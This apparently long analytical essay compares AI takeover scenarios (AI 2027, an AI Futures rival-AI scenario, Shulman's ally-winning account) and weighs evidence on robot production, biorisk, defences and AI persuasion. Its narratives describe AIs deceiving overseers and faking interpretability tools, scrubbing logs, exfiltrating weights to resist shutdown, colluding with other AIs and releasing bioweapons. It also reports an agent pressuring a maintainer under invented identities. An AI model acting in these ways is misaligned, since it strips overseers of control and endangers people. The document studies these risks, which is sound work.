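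Without robots or nanotechnology, Sable would need people to run the power stations, so it could not safely kill everyone. It might still rule them for as long as they needed its cures, so humanity could lose without dying out. Its rule would be fragile if people learned that Sable had caused the cancers. Switching it off might kill many of the patients, but leaving it on would mean trusting the AI that had made them ill. Some governments would probably switch it off, and because Sable would depend on people for power, it could do little to stop them except threaten to withhold treatment.

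## Political trust, a robot economy and a bioweapon: AI 2027

An AI that governments trust is in a much stronger position than Sable, because the people who could stop it see no reason to. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI that wins this trust and then builds robots and weapons with official permission. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and it has two endings. In one, the leading American AI company slows down and people stay in control. In the "race" ending, the company doesn't slow down, and almost everyone is dead by mid-2030.

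Little in the plot of AI 2027 depends on the year in its title. The authors later explained that 2027 was the single year they had thought most likely for AI at this level to arrive, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

### From adviser to central planner

The fictional company OpenBrain has an AI, Agent-4, that does AI research better than any human. In autumn 2027 OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it, partly because the Chinese company DeepCent is only two months behind. OpenBrain wants Agent-4 to design a successor that follows the company's rules. Agent-4 instead designs Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4.

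In November, OpenBrain runs 400,000 copies of Agent-5. Agent-5 has read the company's emails and messages, so it knows what would alarm the committee and makes sure no such evidence appears. It offers to improve power stations, design profitable products, lobby the government for OpenBrain and help the military beat China. The committee is delighted and gives it more freedom.

By December, cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can consult Agent-5 directly, and most of them talk to it for hours a day. It slants its advice to serve its own interests and arranges favours between politicians. It mostly follows the rules. It might blackmail a stubborn official, but only if it were extremely sure of getting away with it.

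In 2028 Agent-5 tells the US military that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons, and promises better ones within months. The Chinese AIs make the same argument to their own government. Both governments bring their AIs into the armed forces and set up special economic zones. In these zones an AI plans all production, and most regulations don't apply. People who have lost their jobs move there for the high pay, and Agent-5 tells them what to do through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year the zones are making a million robots a month.

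DeepCent's AI understands what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same in Agent-5's place. The two have different goals but agree to support each other against humans. In 2029 they propose a peace treaty under which both countries replace their AIs with Consensus-1, a successor that the two AIs design together. Consensus-1 serves those two AIs, although the governments think it will serve both nations.

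Consensus-1 then waits while people enjoy cures for most diseases and a generous income without work. They trust the AI more with each peaceful week. In 2030 the robot economy runs out of space and starts building around human settlements. After about three months of this, Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities. They infect almost everyone without causing alarm, and a chemical spray then triggers them. Most people die within hours, and drones hunt down survivors in places like bunkers and submarines.

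### When do people lose?

AI 2027 places the decisive moment in December 2027, which it describes as probably the last month in which people had "any plausible chance of exercising control over their own future". Consensus-1 releases its weapons about two and a half years later.

In December 2027 Agent-5 has no robot army, and people run every power station. AI 2027 says it could plausibly attempt a coup, but that people could still shut it down. In a note to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that Agent-5 prefers to wait because people still have more physical power, including nuclear weapons, and might stop it for good. A delay of a few years matters very little to an AI that plans to spread through space.

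At the start of 2028, people still have the physical means to shut Agent-5 down. They have lost control only in the sense that nobody in authority is likely to use those means. Almost everyone who could give the order relies on Agent-5, and anyone who warns against it sounds like a conspiracy theorist. People lose the physical means later, as AIs take over weapons and factories. A well-documented leak in the spring of 2028 might still save humanity, although AI 2027 evidently treats it as unlikely that one would come or that officials would believe it.

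The bioweapon therefore matters much less than its place at the end of the story suggests. By the time Consensus-1 uses the weapon to clear people off land it wants, everyone knows that the AIs could overpower them, and most would not resist. In the Sable story, disease comes early and gives people a reason to build robots and obey an AI, whereas in *AI 2027* they have already done both by the time the bioweapon is released.

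### An AI no better than a lobbyist

*AI 2027* deliberately avoids claiming that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything. It says the plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander writes that the team argued about whether to include superhuman persuasion and weakly predicted that it was possible, but found that ruling it out would not change the story much. Experiments on how well AI persuades people are therefore less important to this scenario than they might seem.

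This is believable because Agent-5 mostly encourages people to do what they already want. The committee has decided that the AI is probably safe, nothing has gone wrong since, and officials are afraid of China. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander says the arms race leads both countries to cut corners on safety and pursue full automation over public objections. In the story, China offers major concessions in November 2027 in return for a pause, and most Americans favour talks, but the president refuses because the United States is winning. He makes that choice before Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most of the government, and another president might have chosen differently.

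But the comparison with a lobbyist covers only Agent-5's political skill. A lobbyist usually can't control the safety tests of a client's products, but Agent-5 can interfere with its own. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, it builds a fake tool for reading an AI's thoughts, which gives the right answer in every test and then falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. Agent-5 has also designed much of the system that monitors it, and one of the monitors, Agent-4, is its accomplice.

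The story therefore needs an AI that can deceive its examiners technically, even if its politics are ordinary. The authors acknowledge that the deception could fail. Their AIs reason in strings of numbers, as Sable does. The authors say that if the first AIs to automate AI research still reasoned mostly in honest, readable English, people would notice misalignment much more easily and the story would be more optimistic.

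### A robot economy that doubles in a year

AI 2027 estimates that the special economic zones would double their output in about a year if they had to supply themselves, and faster if they could trade with the human economy. The world economy takes about 20 years to double.

They base this partly on the Second World War, when the United States and other countries converted car factories to make aircraft and tanks. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a million superintelligences could do the same about five times faster. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of Willow Run, a plant Ford built for the US government, which was making a bomber an hour three years after the government first asked for it. Alexander describes the scenario as compressing those three years into one, and says he is sceptical, but only for vague reasons.

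AI 2027 also compares a factory's output with its own weight. Tesla's factory in Shanghai has about 1.6 times the floor space of the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons. If the factory weighed as much per square foot, it would weigh about 590,000 tons. It makes 750,000 cars a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons, so it would produce its own weight in cars in less than five months.

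This comparison is weaker than it looks. A car factory assembles parts made in other factories, using materials from mines and smelters, and an economy that reproduces itself has to reproduce all of these too. If the factories, mines and smelters that supply the Shanghai factory weighed ten times as much as it does, its output would take about four years to match their weight. Cars are also much easier to make than the machines that make them. The authors point out that plants and insects can double within weeks, which shows that physics allows fast reproduction, but nobody knows how to build an industry that works that way.

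Denain and Rivière (2026) provide a more direct check in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* They estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. They then suppose that at the end of 2027, also when Agent-5 begins advising the government, robots suddenly become good enough at manual work to create enormous demand. In that case, they think factories could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that exceeding 15 million a year would require things to go unusually well.

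A million humanoids a month is 12 million a year, and the zones reach that rate two years earlier. New robot factories take six to nine months to build in China and usually at least two years in the West, although converting a car plant can take as little as six months. The world makes only enough precision gearboxes for about 500,000 humanoids a year, so the zones would need 24 times that supply. The fastest wartime growth Denain and Rivière list is in American synthetic rubber production, which grew 4.65-fold a year. At that pace, humanoid production would grow from 16,000 to about 1.6 million in three years.

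However, *AI 2027* doesn't say that all its robots are humanoids. In 2025 the world already made about four million robots a month, counting drones and robot vacuum cleaners. Denain and Rivière also assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that help build other robots. Both choices make their estimate too low for a world with superintelligences. Their work suggests that a million capable robots a month by the end of 2028 is very fast, but it doesn't show that Agent-5 couldn't do it.

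If the zones did reach that rate, and output then doubled every year, the number of robots they built over the next 18 months would be

12 million × (2¹·⁵ − 1) ÷ ln 2 ≈ 32 million

That many robots, working day and night, might be about enough to replace the tens of millions of people Cotra thinks today's AIs depend on, if the robots were as capable as those people.

AI 2027's picture of 2030 requires much more than this. By then the robot economy has filled the zones and "large parts of the ocean". If it covered only 1% of the ocean, about 3.6 million square kilometres, and its area had doubled once a year, it would have covered 900,000 square kilometres two years earlier, before the zones existed. That is roughly the area of France and Germany combined. So either the robot economy grows much faster than one doubling a year, or it fills large parts of the ocean later than 2030.

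A slower robot economy would not necessarily save humanity. Unlike Sable, Consensus-1 has already absorbed its main rival and has government support, so it could wait until 2040 if the robots took that long. But it would have to keep up the deception for ten more years while it still needed human workers.

### Could an AI make such a weapon?

Consensus-1 releases diseases that spread quietly to almost everyone and then, when triggered by a signal, kill within hours. No known disease behaves this way. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, from February 2026, reports that experts doubt even the best virologists could create a lethal, highly contagious pathogen that spread undetected, but are much less sure how long this will remain true. Most of the evidence about AI concerns the easier question of whether a chatbot helps people with laboratory work at all.

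Hong and colleagues, working with the non-profit Active Site, tested this in a randomised trial published the same month. They gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt five biology tasks in a laboratory. About half could use leading AI models from mid-2025, while the rest had only the internet. Four of the roughly 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the similarly sized internet group. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five tasks, but not by enough to rule out chance. A very large benefit to beginners is therefore unlikely, at least from those models, but too few people succeeded to exclude a modest one.

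AI does much better on written tests. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the expert virologists who took a test of practical troubleshooting in virology run by the biosecurity group SecureBio, according to Transformer. The difference suggests that beginners struggle with physical skill as well as with finding the right advice.

AI companies have become more cautious about people who already have that skill. In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with its stricter biological safeguards, and said it was unsure how the model's test results would translate into real-world help for an attacker. In June its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reported that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Consensus-1's weapons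 are novel, so a model that could help with known diseases might still be far from able to design them.

None of this is much evidence about what a superintelligence could do. A trial with novices measures how far good advice can make up for a lack of training, and Consensus-1 doesn't rely on untrained people. By 2030 it has robots, trained staff and well-equipped laboratories, and its predecessor has spent two years developing new medicines with official approval. It doesn't need to hide its purchases or learn to use the equipment. Most of the experts Transformer interviewed were already more worried about skilled attackers than beginners, and Consensus-1 is far more skilled than any of those attackers.

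The trial's result is therefore little reassurance, but AI 2027 gives no evidence that biology allows a weapon with such precise timing. The doubts about how many experiments Yudkowsky's nanotechnology would need apply here too. Unlike Yudkowsky's AI, which has a week and a beaker, Consensus-1 has years and a worldwide research industry, so it is much better placed to run those experiments.

### Eighteen times less infection

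In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin says he thinks the AI wins too easily at the end of the story. He points out that *AI 2027* forecasts cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029. He finds it inconsistent that an AI's destructive powers grow so quickly while people's defences stay almost where they are today.

He imagines three defences against airborne disease. Filters, ventilation and ultraviolet light would make indoor air cleaner. People would learn almost immediately that they were infected and would stay away from others. Treatments would also strengthen the immune system in the nose and lungs. Buterin guesses that these would cut transmission by factors of 4, 3 and 1.5. If the three work independently, they multiply:

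4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

Buterin says this would be enough to stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, and an 18-fold reduction would lower that to between 0.67 and 1. An outbreak shrinks when each case leads to fewer than one new case, so Buterin is right for most of the range, but at the top the outbreak would hold steady. He puts the overall reduction at perhaps 10 to 20 times, and after a tenfold reduction each measles case would still lead to 1.2 to 1.8 new ones, so the disease would keep spreading.

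The factor of 3 is the most doubtful when the disease comes from an AI. It requires a test that recognises a germ nobody has seen before, and people who isolate themselves although they feel well. Without that factor, the reduction is only sixfold, and each measles case would lead to two or three more. To address this, Buterin proposes constantly monitoring the environment for unfamiliar genetic sequences. If that worked, it would detect a quietly spreading epidemic long before everyone was infected.

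Consensus-1 could also rely less on person-to-person spread by infecting more people directly. If each case led to 0.67 others, every person it infected directly would lead to three infections in total, including the first (1 + 0.67 + 0.67² + … ≈ 3). To reach 8.3 billion people, it would have to infect about 2.8 billion of them itself. That is far harder than releasing a small amount of the pathogen and letting it spread, though an AI with factories on every continent might manage it.

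Buterin claims only that the AI could not count on a clean victory, not that people would win a biological war, which he says would still be extremely dangerous. He argues that a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already held a powerful position from attacking.

This fits Consensus-1 quite well, since it delays its attack to be sure of success. But the risk of failure deters an AI only if it expects the survivors to respond. Clippy reveals itself while people still control the electricity, but Consensus-1 controls the weapons, factories and communications when it does, so it could fail the first time and try again.

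### Mirror life and a messier war

Buterin says his biological arguments don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but life on Earth builds its proteins and DNA almost entirely from one form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made yet, would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science that immune systems might largely fail to recognise such bacteria, which could then cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants. They thought making one was probably at least a decade away, and recommended that nobody try unless new evidence showed it would be safe.

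Mirror life would defeat only some of Buterin's defences. A treatment that strengthened ordinary immunity might do little, but an air filter would catch a mirror bacterium as easily as a normal one. Filters would not, however, protect the soil and crops that people need for food.

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, also used mirror life in his takeover story, *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025). His AI, like Agent-5, comes from a leading company that trusts it with its research. The AI provokes a war between the United States and China and uses mirror life as a weapon against humanity, but a small number of people survive. Clymer's story depends less than *AI 2027* on one attack killing everyone at once. But scientists consider mirror life at least ten years away, so Clymer still has to assume that AI speeds up biology enormously.

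Kokotajlo (2025), the scenario's lead author, conceded in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, an online discussion of Buterin's essay, that the real end would probably be messier than in the scenario. He could imagine something closer to a chaotic war than a single clean strike, and said the team had been under pressure to keep the story short and simple. But he thought people would still be in a grim position if the first superintelligence was misaligned and both its company and the US government trusted it.

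### Who would build the defences?

Kokotajlo's main reply to Buterin, which the AI researcher Abram Demski also made in the discussion, is that the misaligned AIs would be building the filters, tests and medicines. By 2029 in the scenario, all the best AIs belong to one coalition. If a defence threatened their plans, they could fail to invent it or supply a version that didn't work.

Buterin assumes that somebody else will have a good AI. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can put lamps and sensors in buildings. Kokotajlo agrees that a well-aligned rival could block any particular attack, but he doesn't expect one to exist, because the leading AIs could drive other companies out of business or encourage governments to merge them.

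Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI could transform the economy, was more hopeful. He suggested that OpenBrain's staff could ask an AI and a group of human experts for separate lists of the 50 most promising defences. If the experts listed an excellent idea that the AI had left out, the staff would have evidence that it was holding back and could try to train it not to. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could fund many impressive defensive projects while neglecting the few that would stop it. He said some employees would become suspicious, but they would never persuade enough of their colleagues that the AI was evil rather than making choices they disagreed with.

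Another participant, Lukas Finnveden, thought pressure from a united company would make a real difference. Kokotajlo agreed, but said he was imagining leaders who trusted the AI and only a few worried employees. The disagreement is partly about what people would do. Davidson's check might well work if OpenBrain ran it early and took the results seriously, but in the story OpenBrain has already ignored stronger evidence against Agent-4.

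They also disagreed about how far behind a defender could be without losing. Kokotajlo feared that an aligned AI six months behind the leader would lose. Davidson thought six months mattered much less if factories and other physical projects took years. Davidson's answer is more convincing the slower the robot economy grows, because a lead in software then takes longer to turn into a lead in weapons.

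Yudkowsky's objection was about human habits: he asked why, before chatbots began causing psychosis, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of it. People often wait for a disaster before they pay for protection, and in *AI 2027* no visible disaster happens before the final one.

*My response to AI 2027* sets out three conditions for its defences to work. Consensus-1 must not control every local security force, be able to hack all the defences at once, or control information so completely that nobody bothers to protect themselves. By 2030 in the scenario, the AI has captured governments and media and its drones and robots far outmatch people, so at least two of these conditions have failed. Buterin's proposals could still change the outcome if people adopted them by 2027 or 2028, while they had independent AIs and could inspect what those AIs built.

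### Taking the pieces away

Humanity would lose even without the bioweapon. People in 2030 would still be unable to vote Consensus-1 out, fight its drones or cut off its power. It might kill them more slowly or push them into smaller and smaller areas, and the survivors that RAND's study of extinction predicts might last for generations. Buterin's objections to the bioweapon, even if all correct, therefore leave most of the story intact.

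The robot economy matters more. Without it, Consensus-1 would need people to run power stations, make chips and serve in its armies. It might advise every government for decades, and few people would want to give up the cures and money it provided. But people could still switch it off if they discovered the deception, so their defeat would last only as long as they trusted it.

Political trust is the hardest part to replace. If the committee had stopped using Agent-4 in October 2027, Agent-5 would not have existed, and so could not have run special economic zones or commanded weapons. Agent-4 would have had to escape and try something like Clippy's or Sable's plan while its makers were already suspicious. But the trust has more than one source. If Agent-5 were less charming, officials would still want its help, and if China dropped out of the race, investors would still want the profits.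 To overcome that trust, people would need strong evidence against the AI while they could still act on it. OpenBrain's safety researchers had such evidence in October 2027 and were right about Agent-4, but only four of the ten committee members voted to stop using it.

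## Winning governments as allies: the AI Futures scenario of rival AIs

In the *AI 2027* ending where people lose, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4. In the other ending, people shut Agent-4 down and it doesn't resist, which Kokotajlo has since called a flaw. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), Agent-4 fights back by asking foreign governments to take it in.

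The new scenario's author, who gives his name only as Steven, also changed the race by putting two American competitors only a month behind OpenBrain. He assumes that it is slightly easier to give an AI the goals its makers intend, that the US government is more competent, and that AIs' ability to persuade matters more.

### From a shutdown order to a dozen hosts

By September 2027, Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to catch it. It could copy itself out of the building, but it would then have little computing power, no alibi and no allies. Instead, it uses its role in OpenBrain's security to let Chinese hackers steal its weights. The Chinese company DeepCent gives the stolen model to its own AI, Deep-1, to study. Deep-1 is misaligned too, and the two agree to work together. Deep-1 gives Agent-4 a place to run in exchange for better algorithms. They mix hundreds of thousands of their copies throughout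 DeepCent's operations so that neither can easily abandon the other.

In October a whistleblower leaks the evidence against Agent-4. The president orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, an AI from the rival company Elaris Labs, to test each other. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is dangerous. But Agent-4 has already removed the worst evidence from its logs and points to anything suspicious in Elara-3's behaviour, so human experts can't be sure which AI to believe. The president has Agent-4 shut down anyway. DeepCent freezes its copies too, but Agent-4 first sends its weights to a few cryptocurrency-mining sites and small cloud companies.

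On 5 November Agent-4 publishes its weights on the internet, so that any government with enough chips can run it. It then contacts the leaders of several dozen countries. It claims that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance, and that the United States will soon have a superintelligence and turn all other countries into client states. Agent-4 offers them the technology and weapons to keep up. It says its hosts will be able to see everything it does and shut it down whenever they like. It also tells leaders who might be tempted that it could help them personally.

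The United States threatens to restrict trade with any country that harbours Agent-4 and to expel its diplomats. It also offers 15% of its AI computing power, and access to Elara-3, to countries that let American inspectors into their large data centres. Its closest allies get a vote on the most important decisions about AI. Many countries accept, but more than a dozen, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, refuse and cautiously start using Agent-4.

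### Why Agent-4 prefers governments to criminals

The host governments get a very capable AI that runs on their own chips. In return, Agent-4 gets computing power, a way into armies and infrastructure, and the attention of hundreds of officials. The American offer might be just as useful to the host governments at first, but the US government doesn't promise them access to later models.

Criminals would gladly run Agent-4 too, but governments have most of the chips and most of the power, and they can defend a data centre against a foreign raid, which few gangs could do. Agent-4 still lets criminals have its weights because it is confident that nobody can change its goals and because it can refuse or deliberately botch any task it dislikes. It makes hackers, gangs and terrorists more effective, then helps governments fight the crime wave. Some governments hand it much of their policing and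 cyberdefence. A few terrorist groups also begin making viruses it has designed.

The two AIs could use all this to take over or to bargain. By late November, Agent-4 aims drones and cruise missiles for many of its hosts and has backdoors in the military software of others. Deep-1, now much improved and renamed Deep-2, controls a large part of China's military technology. Neither has got into any country's nuclear command system. They put their chance of a successful takeover at only 10%, and much of that depends on getting people to fight one another. Waiting would lower their chances, because the Americans have far more chips and Elara-3 will soon outclass them both. But they can already do so much damage that the other side might make concessions to prevent it.

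### Three quarters of the universe

On 4 December Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if America keeps advancing its AI. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure and then stops. Agent-4 and Deep-2 decide that they probably can't start the world war they need, so they offer Elara-3 a deal: they will leave Earth alone if they can have most of everything else. The three AIs agree that Deep-2 will get 50% of space, Agent-4 will get 25%, and Elara-3 will look after the other 25% for the United States and its allies.

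The White House accepts. Other governments hear only about an arms control treaty, which begins with switching off about 90% of the world's AI computing power. Over the next year, factories make new chips that can run only Consensus-1, an AI that the three designed to enforce the treaty and, secretly, their own agreement. The agreement holds, and Elara-3 later helps overthrow China's government and other authoritarian regimes, which realise too late that their AI advisers have betrayed them. People settle the galaxies but can never have more than a quarter of them.

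The defeat is only partial, since people keep Earth and a vast amount of space. Steven writes that the deal could just as plausibly have collapsed into world war, and that he chose the peaceful version largely because it was easier to work out. In comments published with the scenario, Kokotajlo calls the grand treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he says similar things happen quite often in the team's tabletop exercises.

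The two AIs get a remarkably good price for a one-in-ten chance of winning. If people had a 90% chance of keeping everything, they should settle for 25% only if they thought a war would be at least as bad as losing

90% − 25% = 65%

of everything there is to share. The AI Futures Project explains that Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths and is as cautious as the people it represents. That seems reasonable, since most people would give up a great many distant galaxies to prevent a war that might kill billions. But it means that an AI doesn't have to be able to conquer humanity to win a great deal from it.

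### Arguments, lies, threats and payments

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Shulman described an AI that plays human factions against one another. The AI doesn't have time to wait for people to build it a robot army, perhaps because a rival AI might act first. It therefore needs human help early, and it has several ways to get it.

One way the AIs in these stories get human help is persuasion. Shulman's AI might ask why it should obey officials it never had a chance to vote for. Another way is deception. Agent-4 lies about why the Americans shut it down, and Sable's hired workers don't know that they work for an AI.

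An AI's threats can work even on people who know what it is. Shulman imagines an AI that has shown it can make a disease that could kill most of humanity, and asks whether a government would still bomb its data centres. Patel thinks governments would accept terrible losses rather than hand power to an AI. Shulman replies that they would be choosing between certain death now and a promise of good treatment that might be true. The AI could also threaten leaders individually, since it might know where each of them is.

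The AI in Shulman's scenario could also offer the latest technology to North Korea, Russia or China in return for workers and sites where it can build robots and server farms. Countries behind in the AI race might give a lot for that technology. Patel hoped that no government would be stupid enough to accept. Shulman said the AI could hand over some benefits that were easy to check, and that each government would worry about another one taking the deal.

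Finally, an AI can make an honest offer, saying what it wants and keeping its side of the bargain. The December deal is an honest offer to the White House, though it deceives nearly everyone else.

How an AI wins an ally affects how long the help lasts. A deceived ally may leave on learning the truth, a threatened one will look for a way out, and a paid one has a reason to stay as long as the payments continue. Shulman expects an AI to combine these methods but doesn't think any of them is certain to work. He says there is "a lot of resistance to persuasion".

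He also thinks a few allies might be enough if the AI made them much stronger. He recalls that American forces in the Iraq wars inflicted about 100 casualties for each one they suffered, largely because their weapons were better aimed. An AI that improved its allies' targeting by as much could quickly make them too dangerous to attack, and it could then build up its industry on their territory.

### Cortés and the Tlaxcaltecs

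Shulman's main historical example is the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire. In *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), the archaeologist David Carballo rejects the popular story that Hernando Cortés and 500 Spaniards conquered the empire alone. The state of Tlaxcala had stayed independent of the empire for decades. Its people fought the Spaniards when they arrived in September 1519, then joined them and supplied food, local knowledge, a safe place to retreat to and tens of thousands of warriors.

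The Tlaxcaltecs had good reasons for this. Powers in the region usually taxed the peoples they defeated and let them run their own affairs, so the Tlaxcaltecs had no reason to expect the much more direct rule Spain imposed. They did keep some autonomy for the rest of the century, partly by reminding the Spanish king how loyal they had been. Shulman says all the allies were gradually subjugated.

*Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* describes this kind of conquest as a "diplomatic process". A small force wins a battle, which brings it allies for the next one, and some rivals change sides without fighting. If an AI could do the same, it would not need to start out stronger than the rest of the world.

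But the Spaniards had other advantages. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, a history textbook, lists their guns, horses and boldness, the diseases they brought, and the divisions among their enemies. Famous conquests are also a biased sample because they leave out failures like that of Pánfilo de Narváez, who led about 300 men inland through Florida in 1528. Only four survived. Kokotajlo (2020) compared three famous conquests with an AI takeover in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, but warned that he was no historian and that the cases didn't prove anything about AI.

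An AI is weaker than Cortés in that its allies own the machines it runs on, but stronger in that it can advise a dozen governments at once and know what it has told each of them. More worryingly, Patel pointed out that conquerors usually spare most of the people they conquer because much of a territory's value lies in its population, whereas an AI with enough robots would not have that reason to spare them.

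### What the persuasion experiments found

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how well current AIs argue. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a person for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The AIs moved opinion by about 13 or 14 points more than the control chat, and the people trying to persuade did less well:

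| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours, and they could win up to £1,000. In their coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place.

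In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control chat. An AI raised it by about 21 pence, more than three times as much, even though the canvassers' firm had raised money for that charity for years.

Much of the AIs' advantage seems to come from how fast they write. They averaged 294 words a message, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims persuaded people about equally well, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

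In September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AIs' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. About four and a half months after the first donation decision, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new one.

An AI has also tried to persuade someone without being told to. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking test in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity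 to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name.

AISI had deliberately left the internet open and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to think it couldn't solve the task without breaking the rules. AISI doesn't know how far the agent understood that the people were real. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on somebody being careful.

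### From a donation to a government

Participants in the experiments risked at most a pound and heard from one persuader at a time. A president considering whether to host Agent-4 would risk sanctions and perhaps a war, and would also hear from ministers, spies and foreign ambassadors who disagree with it. Hackenburg and colleagues say experienced negotiators and politicians might do better against an AI than the people they tested. They also don't know what effect repeated conversations would have. Persuasion that fades within months would be a poor basis for an alliance unless it were renewed, which an AI inside a government could do every day.

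An AI also needs more than a leader's support. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview, Davidson says that people who attempt a military coup risk the rest of the government and major businesses not going along with it. A leader who announced an alliance with an escaped AI could have the same problem. Agent-4 reduces this risk by starting with small tasks and letting officials get used to it.

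Agent-4 also has an easier job than the experiments suggest, because it doesn't have to change what governments want. Many of them already fear the United States. And it can afford a lot of refusals. Suppose it asked 50 governments, each had only a 5% chance of agreeing, and they decided independently. The chance that at least one agreed would be

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

In reality governments would watch one another, and a harsh American response might deter them all. Still, the world would be safe only if nearly every government with enough chips refused, whereas one maintainer's refusal was enough to protect the software project.

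### Would the allies stay?

Any host government can switch Agent-4 off, and Agent-4 keeps reminding them of this. If one does, Agent-4 still has its other hosts, and the government that left has to compete with neighbours that still use it. That disadvantage is perhaps smaller if the United States offers a good replacement. Having many hosts also makes Agent-4 easier to catch. If one country's intelligence service proved that Agent-4 was arming terrorists, the other hosts would soon hear of it. In the story, Agent-4 explains away such reports by saying that criminals have tampered with its safeguards.

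Steven thinks people would tend to side with an AI that was on their side. Such an AI can tell the truth, while a false story has to stay consistent with everything anyone might check. In his scenario, human support gives Elara-3 the chips it needs to catch up. But he also lists advantages for the misaligned AIs, which can break the law, act without waiting for permission, and concentrate on fields where attack is easier than defence. He thinks Agent-4 and Deep-2 would have taken over given more time.

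One reader thought the scenario was too hopeful about the public. In it, four hospital patients die after an AI removes a safety check from software that dispenses medicine. The AI knew this could cause overdoses and didn't tell the engineers. The outrage prepares Americans to take Agent-4 seriously. The reader expected people to forget such a story within a day or so, and to forget the evidence against Agent-4 just as quickly.

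### Can anyone enforce the deal?

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein uses a standard theory of why wars happen. War is destructive, so both sides should prefer a deal that gives each roughly what it could expect to win by fighting. They may fight anyway if they disagree about who is stronger or can't trust each other to keep the deal. Goldstein thinks both problems are especially likely between AIs and people, because AIs' abilities are hard to measure and may jump suddenly. If an AI has a 10% chance of winning today and will have a 90% chance next year, people would have little reason to trust its promise to settle for a tenth of what is at stake, and so would have a reason to attack at once.

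In the AI Futures scenario, the balance of power is shifting the other way. Elara-3 will soon be strong enough to break the agreement, so Agent-4 and Deep-2 need a guarantee, which Consensus-1 provides. Until enough of the new chips exist, everyone has to rely on inspections, surveillance and cut cables.

Several people debated such deals in the online discussion Kokotajlo started about Buterin's essay. Finnveden thought that if there were several misaligned superintelligences and no aligned one, they would probably unite against humanity and divide what they won. A commenter called GideonF was less sure, arguing that one of three AIs might do better by siding with people against the other two if people offered it 80% of the future instead of the third it would get by joining the other AIs.

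Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, said that people could not make a real deal with a superintelligence because they could neither check nor enforce it. The AI would betray them once it no longer needed them. Asking it for tools to verify its promises wouldn't help, since it would design the tools to fool them. Even a mathematical proof might exploit a bug in the software that checked it, or a mistake that people reliably make. Finnveden agreed with GideonF that the outcome was uncertain, but he doubted that humanity would credibly offer so much of the future.

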